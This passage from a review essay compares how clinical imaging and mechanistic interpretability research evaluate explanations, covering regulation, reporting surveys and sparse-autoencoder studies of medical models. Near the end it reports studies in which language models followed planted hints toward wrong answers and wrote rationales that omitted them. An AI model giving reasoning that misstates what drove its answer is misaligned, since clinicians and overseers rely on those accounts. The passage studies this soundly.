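Lago and colleagues offer one candidate, a scorecard to accompany any explanation method in a medical device. It has four descriptive items and one entry for each of their four criteria. Their own experiment on synthetic mammograms supplies most of what a developer would enter for Ablation CAM:

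| Item | What the developer reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Name, description, type, reference and software | Ablation CAM, a post-hoc method that makes a heatmap for one image at a time |
| Context of use | Audience, task and model | Clinicians; finding breast lesions; a network called Faster R-CNN |
| Limitations and recommendations | Assumptions, known failures and advice on use | Tested only on synthetic images |
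| Validation setting | Design of the tests, including any user study | 150 images, half of them with a lesion; no user study |
| Consistency | Similarity of heatmaps after small changes to the image | Lower radiation dose; rotated images |
| Plausibility | Agreement with expert markings or another reference | Overlap with the known position of the lesion |
| Fidelity | Agreement with how the model works | Effect of randomising layers or covering the top region |
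| Usefulness | Effect on users' accuracy or speed | Not measured |

The third item may be the most valuable because developers would have to list cases in which the method fails or misleads. A paper that presents a few good-looking heatmaps can easily omit these cases.

When Lago and colleagues tested consistency by changing the radiation dose or rotating the image, the similarity of the heatmaps fluctuated noticeably even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. This result would be worth disclosing, since a manufacturer who reported only accuracy would miss it.

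But a developer could fill in the whole card and still leave its fidelity entry impossible to interpret, because Lago and colleagues' description of the card does not call for a confidence interval, a comparison with a random heatmap or a statement of what replaced the covered region. Poolpol and colleagues' deletion tests showed how much the choice of replacement matters.

A similar card could be useful for circuits. Its overview would list the six choices that make up an ablation, which vary between studies.

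### Disclosure rules in the United States

Manufacturers of medical devices have to satisfy regulators as well as reviewers. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the labelling of an AI device include an explanation of what the output means, the known limitations, and performance figures with confidence intervals. It also recommends explaining any visualisations that "add context to the model output", which would include heatmaps.

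The manufacturer would therefore have to explain the heatmap to users, but the list does not include evidence that the heatmap is faithful. The draft's separate list for a device's public summary includes the class of model, the data and the statistical confidence of predictions, but not visualisations. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA still lists the final version among documents it plans to issue.

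Another American rule does refer to the reasons behind a recommendation. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 29 January, sets out the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

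Software has to meet all four conditions, so a program that reads X-rays remains a device no matter how good its explanations are. For software that can qualify, the agency recommends disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, according to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt. A doctor could read all of this and still not know why the software made a recommendation for a particular patient.

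In 2024, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts also published joint principles on transparency. Durak and colleagues note that the principles are non-binding and encourage manufacturers to describe a device's performance, limitations, data and, where appropriate, algorithm.

A device can be authorised without being tested with users. Fotopoulos cites a review of devices authorised by the agency, which found that only 5% of radiology devices with available documentation had been tested prospectively, and 8% had been tested with a person working with the AI.

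### Disclosure rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the hospitals that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover performance, limitations and human oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education.

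Even then, patients will not be able to use the Act to demand a technical explanation of a device's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not cover medical devices. EU data-protection law requires transparency about some automated decisions, but it does not create a general right to such explanations either.

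The AI Act will often not apply to mechanistic researchers, because it exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption remains in the amended text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It would cover a small network trained for an interpretability experiment, but it would not cover a commercial chatbot merely because its developer also studies it.

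### What clinical papers report

Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies from January 2016 to January 2021. Of these, 179 used some method of explanation, usually heatmaps, but only one of them formally measured the quality of its explanations. Nearly all of these studies came out too early for CLAIM to have influenced them.

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviews 371 more recent studies. Of these, 178 (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. Another 104 relied on experts or users, 10 on quantitative metrics and 8 on clinical knowledge, while 74 combined several approaches. A few studies fell into more than one group. Even if all 74 combined evaluations included a quantitative metric, at least 287 studies (77%) used none. The share in the wider literature may be higher, because the review excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially.

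Many papers on medical AI include no explanation of the model's output, not even a heatmap. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used an explanation method. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in similar settings. Fifteen never mentioned explainability, three used explanations only during development, and two showed them to clinical users. None of the studies checked whether users understood the explanations.

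Chen, Gomez and colleagues found much the same in 68 papers published up to July 2021 that aimed to make imaging models transparent. Clinicians and engineers co-wrote 33 of the papers, but only three papers reported an evaluation with the intended users, and none reported asking users what they needed before building the model.

### Evaluations with medical professionals

*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 papers that involved medical professionals, selected from 5,295 database records and published between 2018 and 2023. Most had ten or fewer participants, and most reported a positive or mixed effect.

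| Feature of the study | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Participants made decisions about cases | 18 |
| Participants only gave opinions or did other substitute tasks | 24 |
| Assessed the explanation with nothing to compare it to | 16 |
| Did not test results statistically | 29 |
| Registered the study in advance | 0 |
| Reported a positive effect | 21 |

The lack of statistical tests is more serious when samples are small. If ten clinicians use an explanation that has no effect, and each is equally likely to do better or worse with it, at least seven will do better in 17% of such studies. A researcher who runs no test could report that result as a success.

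Babakov and colleagues suggest that the lack of statistical testing encourages optimism. They found that 15 of the 28 papers without a statistical test (54%) reported positive effects, compared with 6 of the 13 papers with one (46%). One more positive result in the second group would have removed the difference. Many positive claims therefore lack statistical support, but these figures don't show that leaving out the test leads to more of them.

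The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Fourteen papers compared professionals working alone with professionals who had an AI with explanations. If professionals do better with the AI, its predictions alone may account for the improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanations, a study also needs a condition in which professionals see only the predictions, as in Gaube and colleagues' 2024 study of brain bleeds on head CT scans. Babakov and colleagues' breakdown of results by aim includes only two papers whose aim was to compare an AI with explanations to the same AI without them.

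Most of the papers showed readers what the explanation looked like, but about half described the participants' full interface only in words, which would make the experiment hard for another team to repeat. Gaube and colleagues' annotations and Pesapane and colleagues' heatmaps suggest that the details of presentation can matter. In 29 papers, it was also unclear whether the study took place online or in person.

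### Preprints and conferences

Mechanistic researchers usually post a preprint as soon as a paper is ready. Preprint servers check that a submission is a research paper on a suitable subject, but they don't review its results.

Many authors then submit the paper to a machine-learning conference. Typically three or four reviewers, mostly other machine-learning researchers, assess it over several weeks, and the authors can reply before the organisers decide. Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit went through this process at ICLR. ICLR posts its reviews online, including those of most rejected papers, whereas medical journals rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a paper.

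NeurIPS, another large conference, requires a checklist with every paper, which is the closest equivalent to a medical reporting guideline. Authors state whether they have discussed limitations, shared code, reported error bars or other statistical information, and obtained approval for any research on people. They can answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist covers machine learning in general, so it has no questions about the type of ablation or whether an explanation is faithful.

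### Company pages and forums

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, including Ameisen and colleagues' "Circuit Tracing". The company's researchers often ask outsiders for comments before publication, but no independent editor can reject an article. The format comes from an earlier series on circuits in the online journal *Distill*. That series combined short invited articles with critical commentary. A 2022 article on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, also printed comments from outside researchers, some of whom had replicated parts of the work.

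The site also publishes informal notes, such as Olah's on an unfaithful transcoder. A reader who follows a link to one from another paper may not notice that it is less authoritative than a long, carefully checked article.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that most early mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, where readers respond with comments and votes. Commenters can point out errors within hours, but nobody has to look for them, and the author decides whether to correct them.

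Bibliographic databases do not index such posts. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched one database for mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, they found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for interpretable machine learning. Medical reviewers search databases to count how many studies ran a particular test. The same method would miss much of mechanistic research, which may be why the field has no obvious counterpart to the surveys of clinical practice.

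### Replications and negative results

Many mechanistic experiments are easy to repeat because the models and code are public. Miller and colleagues, for example, could download GPT-2 small and rerun Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test with other types of ablation, without recruiting new participants or getting another hospital's permission. Mueller and colleagues go further with a benchmark that tests competing methods on the same models and inputs.

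Repeating a clinical study is harder. Among the 371 cancer-imaging studies, 65 shared their code and 149 used only open data. Another 85 used private data, generally from hospitals that cannot freely publish their patients' scans.

Mechanistic research is less open when it studies a company's private models. For example, outsiders cannot rerun experiments on the unreleased 18-layer model in "Circuit Tracing". Anthropic released tools in 2025 for applying the method to open models, so others can check whether it works on those models, but they cannot check whether a published graph of the private model is correct.

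Both fields report negative results, which in medicine often appear within a larger trial and in mechanistic work may appear in a forum post. Jabbour and colleagues' trial, for example, found that heatmaps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on the Alignment Forum that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and that it would give research on them a lower priority. The post reached other researchers quickly, but the database searches that medical reviewers use would not find it.

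### The split from language-processing research

Language-processing researchers had been studying the internals of their models for years before mechanistic researchers turned to language models. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the two groups worked separately at first and were mostly unaware of each other. When mechanistic researchers began submitting work to academic venues, many language-processing researchers accused them of "rediscovering" methods that had already been developed and refined. Probing, for example, long predates the mechanistic field, but many people now class it as a mechanistic method.

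The complaint was partly about credit, but someone who reinvents a method without reading earlier work is also likely to repeat its mistakes. Language-processing researchers had already argued at length over whether attention weights explain anything. They had also learned that a probe can succeed by learning the task itself, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this.

Mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of a model's computation gave a deeper understanding of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit partly supports this, even if the methods behind it were old, because it describes how 26 attention heads work together, whereas a probe only shows that some activations contain a piece of information.

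Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to productive exchange. The 2025 competition on Mueller and colleagues' circuit benchmark also suggests this, because it took place at BlackboxNLP, a workshop that language-processing researchers founded in 2018.

### Two sets of norms

The clinical entries below draw on the surveys. The mechanistic entries are a rougher judgement because they have no similar surveys to draw on, and they are based mainly on studies of circuits in language models.

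| | Typical clinical paper | Typical mechanistic paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Hundreds or thousands of scans; often ten clinicians or fewer if there is a user study | One or a few models, and hundreds or thousands of short texts, often generated from templates |
| Baseline | Often none for the explanation | The full model, random components or a rival method |
| Uncertainty | Reported for diagnostic accuracy more often than for explanations | Often an average score, with little on how it varies between inputs or types of ablation |
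| Human participants | Clinicians in a minority of papers, with ethics approval where required | Usually none |
| Code | Shared in 18% of cancer-imaging studies | Often shared, but some models are private |
| Review | Journal peer review | Conference review after a preprint; comments only for forum posts and most company pages |

The clinical rules exist because a mistake can harm a patient. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial with disappointing results, and ethics committees protect people who cannot judge the research for themselves. These rules are worth the delay when a hospital is deciding whether to use a device.

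However, they mostly concern the patients and the accuracy of the diagnosis, so a paper can follow all of them and still present an untested heatmap. A paper that does test its heatmaps can still have other weaknesses. *StoneXAI-Net* ran deletion and insertion tests on its kidney-stone network, and avoided a circular check by testing a different heatmap method from those that had supplied the network's training labels. But it divided the data by image and not by patient, so images of one person may have been in both the training and test sets. The published paper discloses this weakness and acknowledges that the results need confirmation at the level of patients.

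The publishing norms of mechanistic interpretability suit research in which errors do little harm and anyone with a computer can check for them. Fast publication lets other groups build on a result or refute it within months, and requiring a year of review for every experiment on GPT-2 small would not protect anyone.

The weakness is that papers can be published without anyone having checked their results. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% had been public for well over a year before Miller and colleagues showed how much it depended on the type of ablation. Authors can also try many settings and report the one with the best score. Mahale's thousands of searches for the same circuit show how much choice they have. Registering the settings before the final test would take almost no effort, since the experiments don't involve patients, but no major machine-learning conference requires it.

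## Mechanistic methods on medical models

Several recent papers apply mechanistic methods to medical models. They describe a model's internals to other researchers and usually add that doctors will be able to inspect or trust the result, so the standards of both fields apply. The four 2026 studies compared below all use sparse autoencoders, which convert a list of activations into a longer list of feature values, most of which are zero.

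### Anatomy in image models

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of CT and MRI images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces from an image. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a network that specialises in biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose network. The researchers had 909,873 images from ten institutions and kept all the scans from three of the institutions for testing.

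They write that the features "faithfully" reconstruct the embeddings, meaning that the sparse autoencoder's output is numerically close to its input. Depending on the settings, it reproduced 89% to 94% of the variation in BiomedParse's embeddings and 65% to 84% of that in DINOv3's. Reconstruction accuracy does not show how either network computes an embedding from an image.

A control experiment showed that this evidence is weak. Sparse autoencoders reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in the embeddings of an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. These features were of little use for recognising anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the trained network's full embeddings.

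Wesp and colleagues also report that ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance. This is a percentage of the model's AUC. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so it would recover 55%. The ten features recovered about 73% of the performance above guessing. Like a probe, the test does not show whether a network uses the information in the features.

MedGemma 27B, a medical language model, wrote a description of each feature from images that strongly activated it. A separate run of the same model then had to pick that description out of five. It chose correctly for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. However, the second run used the same images as the first, so the test does not show whether the descriptions fit new images. The features tested were also the ones that responded most consistently to particular organs. No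 clinician checked the descriptions, and the dataset excluded diseased patients, so the study does not show whether any feature represents a tumour.

### Diagnoses in language models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for diagnoses inside 11 open language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a diagnosis code assigned by a professional coder. They grouped the codes into 17 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. These expert labels avoid the errors that a language model can make when it names features.

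For each chapter *C*, they averaged the features *a* over notes inside and outside the chapter, and converted the difference back into the model's own activations:

*v*<sub>C</sub> = *W*<sub>dec</sub>(mean of *a* inside *C* − mean of *a* outside *C*).

They call the resulting direction a concept centre. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a chapter had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 on new notes. The features were also fairly specific, since fewer than one of a chapter's ten best features in these models became active on notes from a neighbouring chapter.

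The notes still contained a section with the doctor's discharge diagnosis, so a feature might respond to that section and not to the rest of the case. A diagnosis by itself activated only two or three of the ten features, which suggests that they respond to more than the name of a disease. But a long note also gives features many more chances to activate than a short phrase does. Removing the diagnosis section would be a better test.

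To test whether the directions affect the output, the researchers asked each model which chapter a note belonged to and added the correct chapter's direction to the model's activations. In Qwen3-8B-Base, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.069, from a baseline of 0.376. Random directions of the same size accounted for some of this increase, leaving 0.044 specific to the chapter. The researchers also tested the directions of wrong chapters and directions built from shuffled labels.

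The researchers conclude that all 11 models causally use the concept centres. The evidence is good for the Qwen models but uneven for the Gemma models. In two of the six Gemma models, the confidence interval for the effect included zero. In a third, MedGemma-4B, random directions worked slightly better than the correct one, perhaps because the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on its parent model.

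Adding a direction shows that it affects a model's output, but not that it is necessary. The researchers also subtracted the directions, which is closer to an ablation, and this lowered the probability of the correct answer. But a large subtraction can produce activations that no real note would produce.

The published prompt contains an error that could affect these results. From the seventh chapter on, it lists each chapter's name beside the codes of the next one. For example, codes 390–459 cover circulatory disease, but the prompt puts them beside "Diseases of the Sense Organs". This affects 11 of the 17 answer options. If the models saw this prompt, a heart attack matched one option by name and another by code. The paper's chapter counts also add up to 9,217 notes, not 8,617. These mistakes make the exact size of the effect hard to trust, but they don't explain why the correct direction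 usually worked better than a random one.

The chapter was almost equally easy to read at every depth of Qwen3-8B-Base, but changing the strength of the direction moved the probability of the correct answer by 0.283 at some layers and only 0.022 at others. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in MedGemma. It identified a feature at layer 17 that could change the model's answer about a chest X-ray when someone reworded the question. Retraining much earlier layers was the most effective fix, so finding a feature is not enough to determine where to repair the model.

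Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues also tested three models on a more realistic task, writing free-text diagnoses. Adding the correct chapter's direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. This requires knowing the correct chapter in advance, though a hospital can often guess it from the department treating the patient.

Finally, an orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers from one of the models. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer with higher activation of the musculoskeletal direction. They did so in 55.7% of the 194 judgements that expressed a preference, which is not significantly more than half. Among the 50 judgements with the largest differences in activation, they did so in 76%. But the analysis plan described in the paper does not mention dividing the pairs by the size of the difference, and the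 two raters judged the same answers, so the 50 judgements are not independent. The raters also saw only the answers, not the features.

### Word scores for Alzheimer's disease

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) combined sparse autoencoders with the kind of explanation usually used in the clinical field. The model, ModernBERT, read text generated from patients' test results and other records, and distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 72% accuracy. The explanation was a heatmap over the words.

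The researchers applied six scoring methods to the model's last layer, with and without a sparse autoencoder, and trained another network to combine the scores. They judged the results mainly by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input or output changes slightly. Adding the sparse autoencoder lowered one measure of instability from 5.05 to 1.62 for Alzheimer's patients. It also made the scores less concentrated on a few words, which the researchers consider a disadvantage.

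These measures do not test faithfulness. The combining network's training objective also included them, so a good score partly shows that the training worked. For the two-way diagnosis, the explanations were even more stable on BrainLat, a dataset of Latin American patients, although ModernBERT's accuracy there was only 55%.

The researchers then gave the highlighted text to ChatGPT and asked for its clinical significance. The highlights pointed to artefacts of the task, such as counts of instructions, when the method left out the sparse autoencoder, and to recognisable signs of cognitive decline when it was included. Mamalakis and colleagues count this as an improvement, but if ModernBERT was relying on the artefacts, the explanation that highlighted them was more faithful. Deleting the artefacts and checking whether the diagnosis changed would show which explanation was more faithful.

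The answer matters because the researchers suggest using the highlights to choose a smaller set of cognitive tests for patients. Two versions of their method both highlighted a questionnaire about daily activities for Alzheimer's patients, but the other leading sources of information differed between versions.

### Unstable cancer staging

In *Understanding clinical reasoning variability in medical large language models*, Modi, Krull and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B on physician-validated cancer cases to which they had made 355 systematic changes. The models' staging accuracy shifted by over 50% when only the prompt format changed. The models also gave definite stages for cases that did not contain enough information to determine the stage.

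Modi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens from clinical notes. In MedGemma, strongly active features represented the identity of words and weakly active ones represented their meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread this information more evenly. Modi and colleagues link this difference in encoding to the effects of retrieval interventions, and warn that an intervention that helps one model may harm another. But the two models also differ in size and training, so comparing them cannot show that encoding causes the interventions' effects to differ. An experiment that changed the encoding within one model would be stronger evidence.

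### The four studies compared

| | Wesp and colleagues | Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues | Mamalakis and colleagues | Modi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a good explanation | Features that reproduce embeddings and match a description | Features that respond to one chapter and directions that change answers | Stable scores concentrated on few words | Features that show how a model encodes words and context |
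| Intervention inside the model | None | Added and subtracted directions, with controls | Only in one of the six scoring methods, not as a test of the result | Compared retrieval interventions across models |
| Held-out or outside data | Three held-out institutions | Held-out notes; text from patients' questions | Held-out patients; BrainLat | 355 altered versions of cancer cases |
| Clinicians' part | None; a language model named and checked the features | Professional coders labelled notes; two raters compared answers | None; ChatGPT interpreted the highlights | Physicians validated the cases |
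| Effect on decisions | Not measured in doctors | Measured in the models' diagnoses, not in doctors' | Not measured in doctors | Measured in the models' cancer staging |

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues give the strongest evidence that something inside a model affects its output. Wesp and colleagues' random-weight network is the most useful control for testing the claim that a sparse autoencoder is faithful. None of these results shows that an explanation would help a doctor.

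### Testing written rationales

Doctors are more likely to encounter a language model's written step-by-step reasons than a heatmap or a circuit. Researchers can test whether these reasons affected the model's answer, using methods similar to those for heatmaps and circuits.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from medical licensing exams. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced the quoted words in the question with "[REDACTED]", one step at a time, and asked again. If a model cited a patient's silver hair as its reason for a diagnosis, for example, they would redact the silver hair and check whether the diagnosis changed.

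This is a deletion test that removes a quotation instead of a highlighted image patch. About 10% of the deletions changed the answer. As with images, redundant findings can make this figure too low, and the redaction marker may disturb the model as a black square does. The study did not redact random phrases for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 10% is low.

Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The confusion comes from comparing two rates with different denominators. ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. If 5% of deletions spoiled a correct answer and 33% rescued a wrong one, the rescue rate would be 28 percentage points higher, as the study reports. But about 4.6 answers would be spoiled and only 2.6 rescued, so accuracy would fall by 2 points,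 which is also what the study reports. (The 5% and 33% are estimates that fit both published figures.)

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, and the other two models almost never did. The researchers knew that the hint had changed many answers, so a rationale that left it out omitted a real cause.

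The redaction test cannot find such omissions, because it removes only what the model cited. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) also measured the influence of concepts that a model did not cite. On one medical question, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status, although changing it affected the answer more than changing any other concept.

### Editing the question and the rationale

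*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 language models by editing both the questions and the models' written reasoning. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. With "acute" changed to "chronic", Llama 3.1 still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

For the 11 models whose reasoning they had stored, they recorded whether the rationale mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. They report three of the percentages in the table below, and the other two follow by subtraction.

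| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the edit | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Rationale does not mention the edit | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Xu, Gao and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. But two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A faithful rationale need not mention an edit to the patient's age if the edit did not influence the answer. The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because in those cases the edit changed the answer and the rationale did not mention it.

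In a separate test, the researchers kept the question the same but altered the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, replacing an important word or inserting filler. The model then continued from the altered text. This resembles an ablation because it changes an intermediate step and measures the effect on the output. Accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points in 12 of the 14 models.

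The model could still read the question, though, and might have solved it again without using the damaged reasoning, much as backup heads in GPT-2 took over from the name movers. Average accuracy can also hide changes to individual answers if as many become right as become wrong. But nine of the open models also answered directly, without written reasoning, and did about as well, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points. Together, the tests suggest that these models mostly did not need their rationales to answer multiple-choice questions.

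Xu, Gao and colleagues call such a rationale decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from an unfaithful rationale, which misdescribes what did drive the answer. A model might diagnose pneumonia because of a fever and a cough, and only then write that these symptoms suggest pneumonia. That statement would be true, even though editing it would not change the diagnosis.

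Even a large effect from editing a model's reasoning would not prove that the model normally relies on that reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out that medical models that read both images and text may defer to whatever text they receive. If researchers insert "the scan shows a fracture" and the model then reports a fracture, it may only be following the inserted sentence. The study adds controls to distinguish this deference from reliance on the model's own reasoning.

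A correct answer also does not show that a rationale is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 exam questions and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. This may be because easy questions contain more redundant clues.

### What evaluators would still ask

A mechanistic evaluator would want Wesp and colleagues to remove features and see what the classifier can no longer do. If removing a "liver" feature made it miss livers but still recognise kidneys, and removing random features did not have this effect, the name would have some causal support. For the concept centres, the next steps would be to correct the prompt, delete the diagnosis section and ablate the directions. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues have already partly tested whether the directions are unique. They trained a new sparse autoencoder for one model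 and got similar directions for all 17 chapters, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835.

None of the four studies traces a computation from input to output. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* warns that a sparse autoencoder describes particular layers, not a model's entire reasoning. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, make the more ambitious claim that language models diagnose patients by two parallel mechanisms, pattern matching and multi-step reasoning. Evaluating that claim would require testing whether disabling one mechanism leaves the other working, and whether the transcoders follow the same steps as the models.

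Mechanistic methods could also help explain why rationales omit hints. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how MedGemma-27B justifies wrong suggestions from users and found that the bias was highly distributed, so it may be difficult to remove by changing a few features.

Clinical evaluators would first consider the patients and the clinical decision. They would ask Wesp and colleagues for scans that show disease, and ask Mamalakis and colleagues whether dropping a low-ranked cognitive test makes diagnoses worse. They would also want clinicians to check the features' names and a reader study to compare doctors who see the features with doctors who see only the model's prediction.

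Clinical evaluators would want written rationales tested on cases closer to practice than multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending Afolabi and colleagues' test to diagnoses that models write in their own words, and running it alongside ratings of the answers. Evaluators would also want to know which failures could harm patients. Xu, Gao and colleagues made a start on this by asking two clinicians to review 75 answers that had changed after an edit. Both clinicians judged 10 of the changes harmful, including a case resembling sepsis that a model reclassified as non-urgent after the researchers altered the patient's demographic details.
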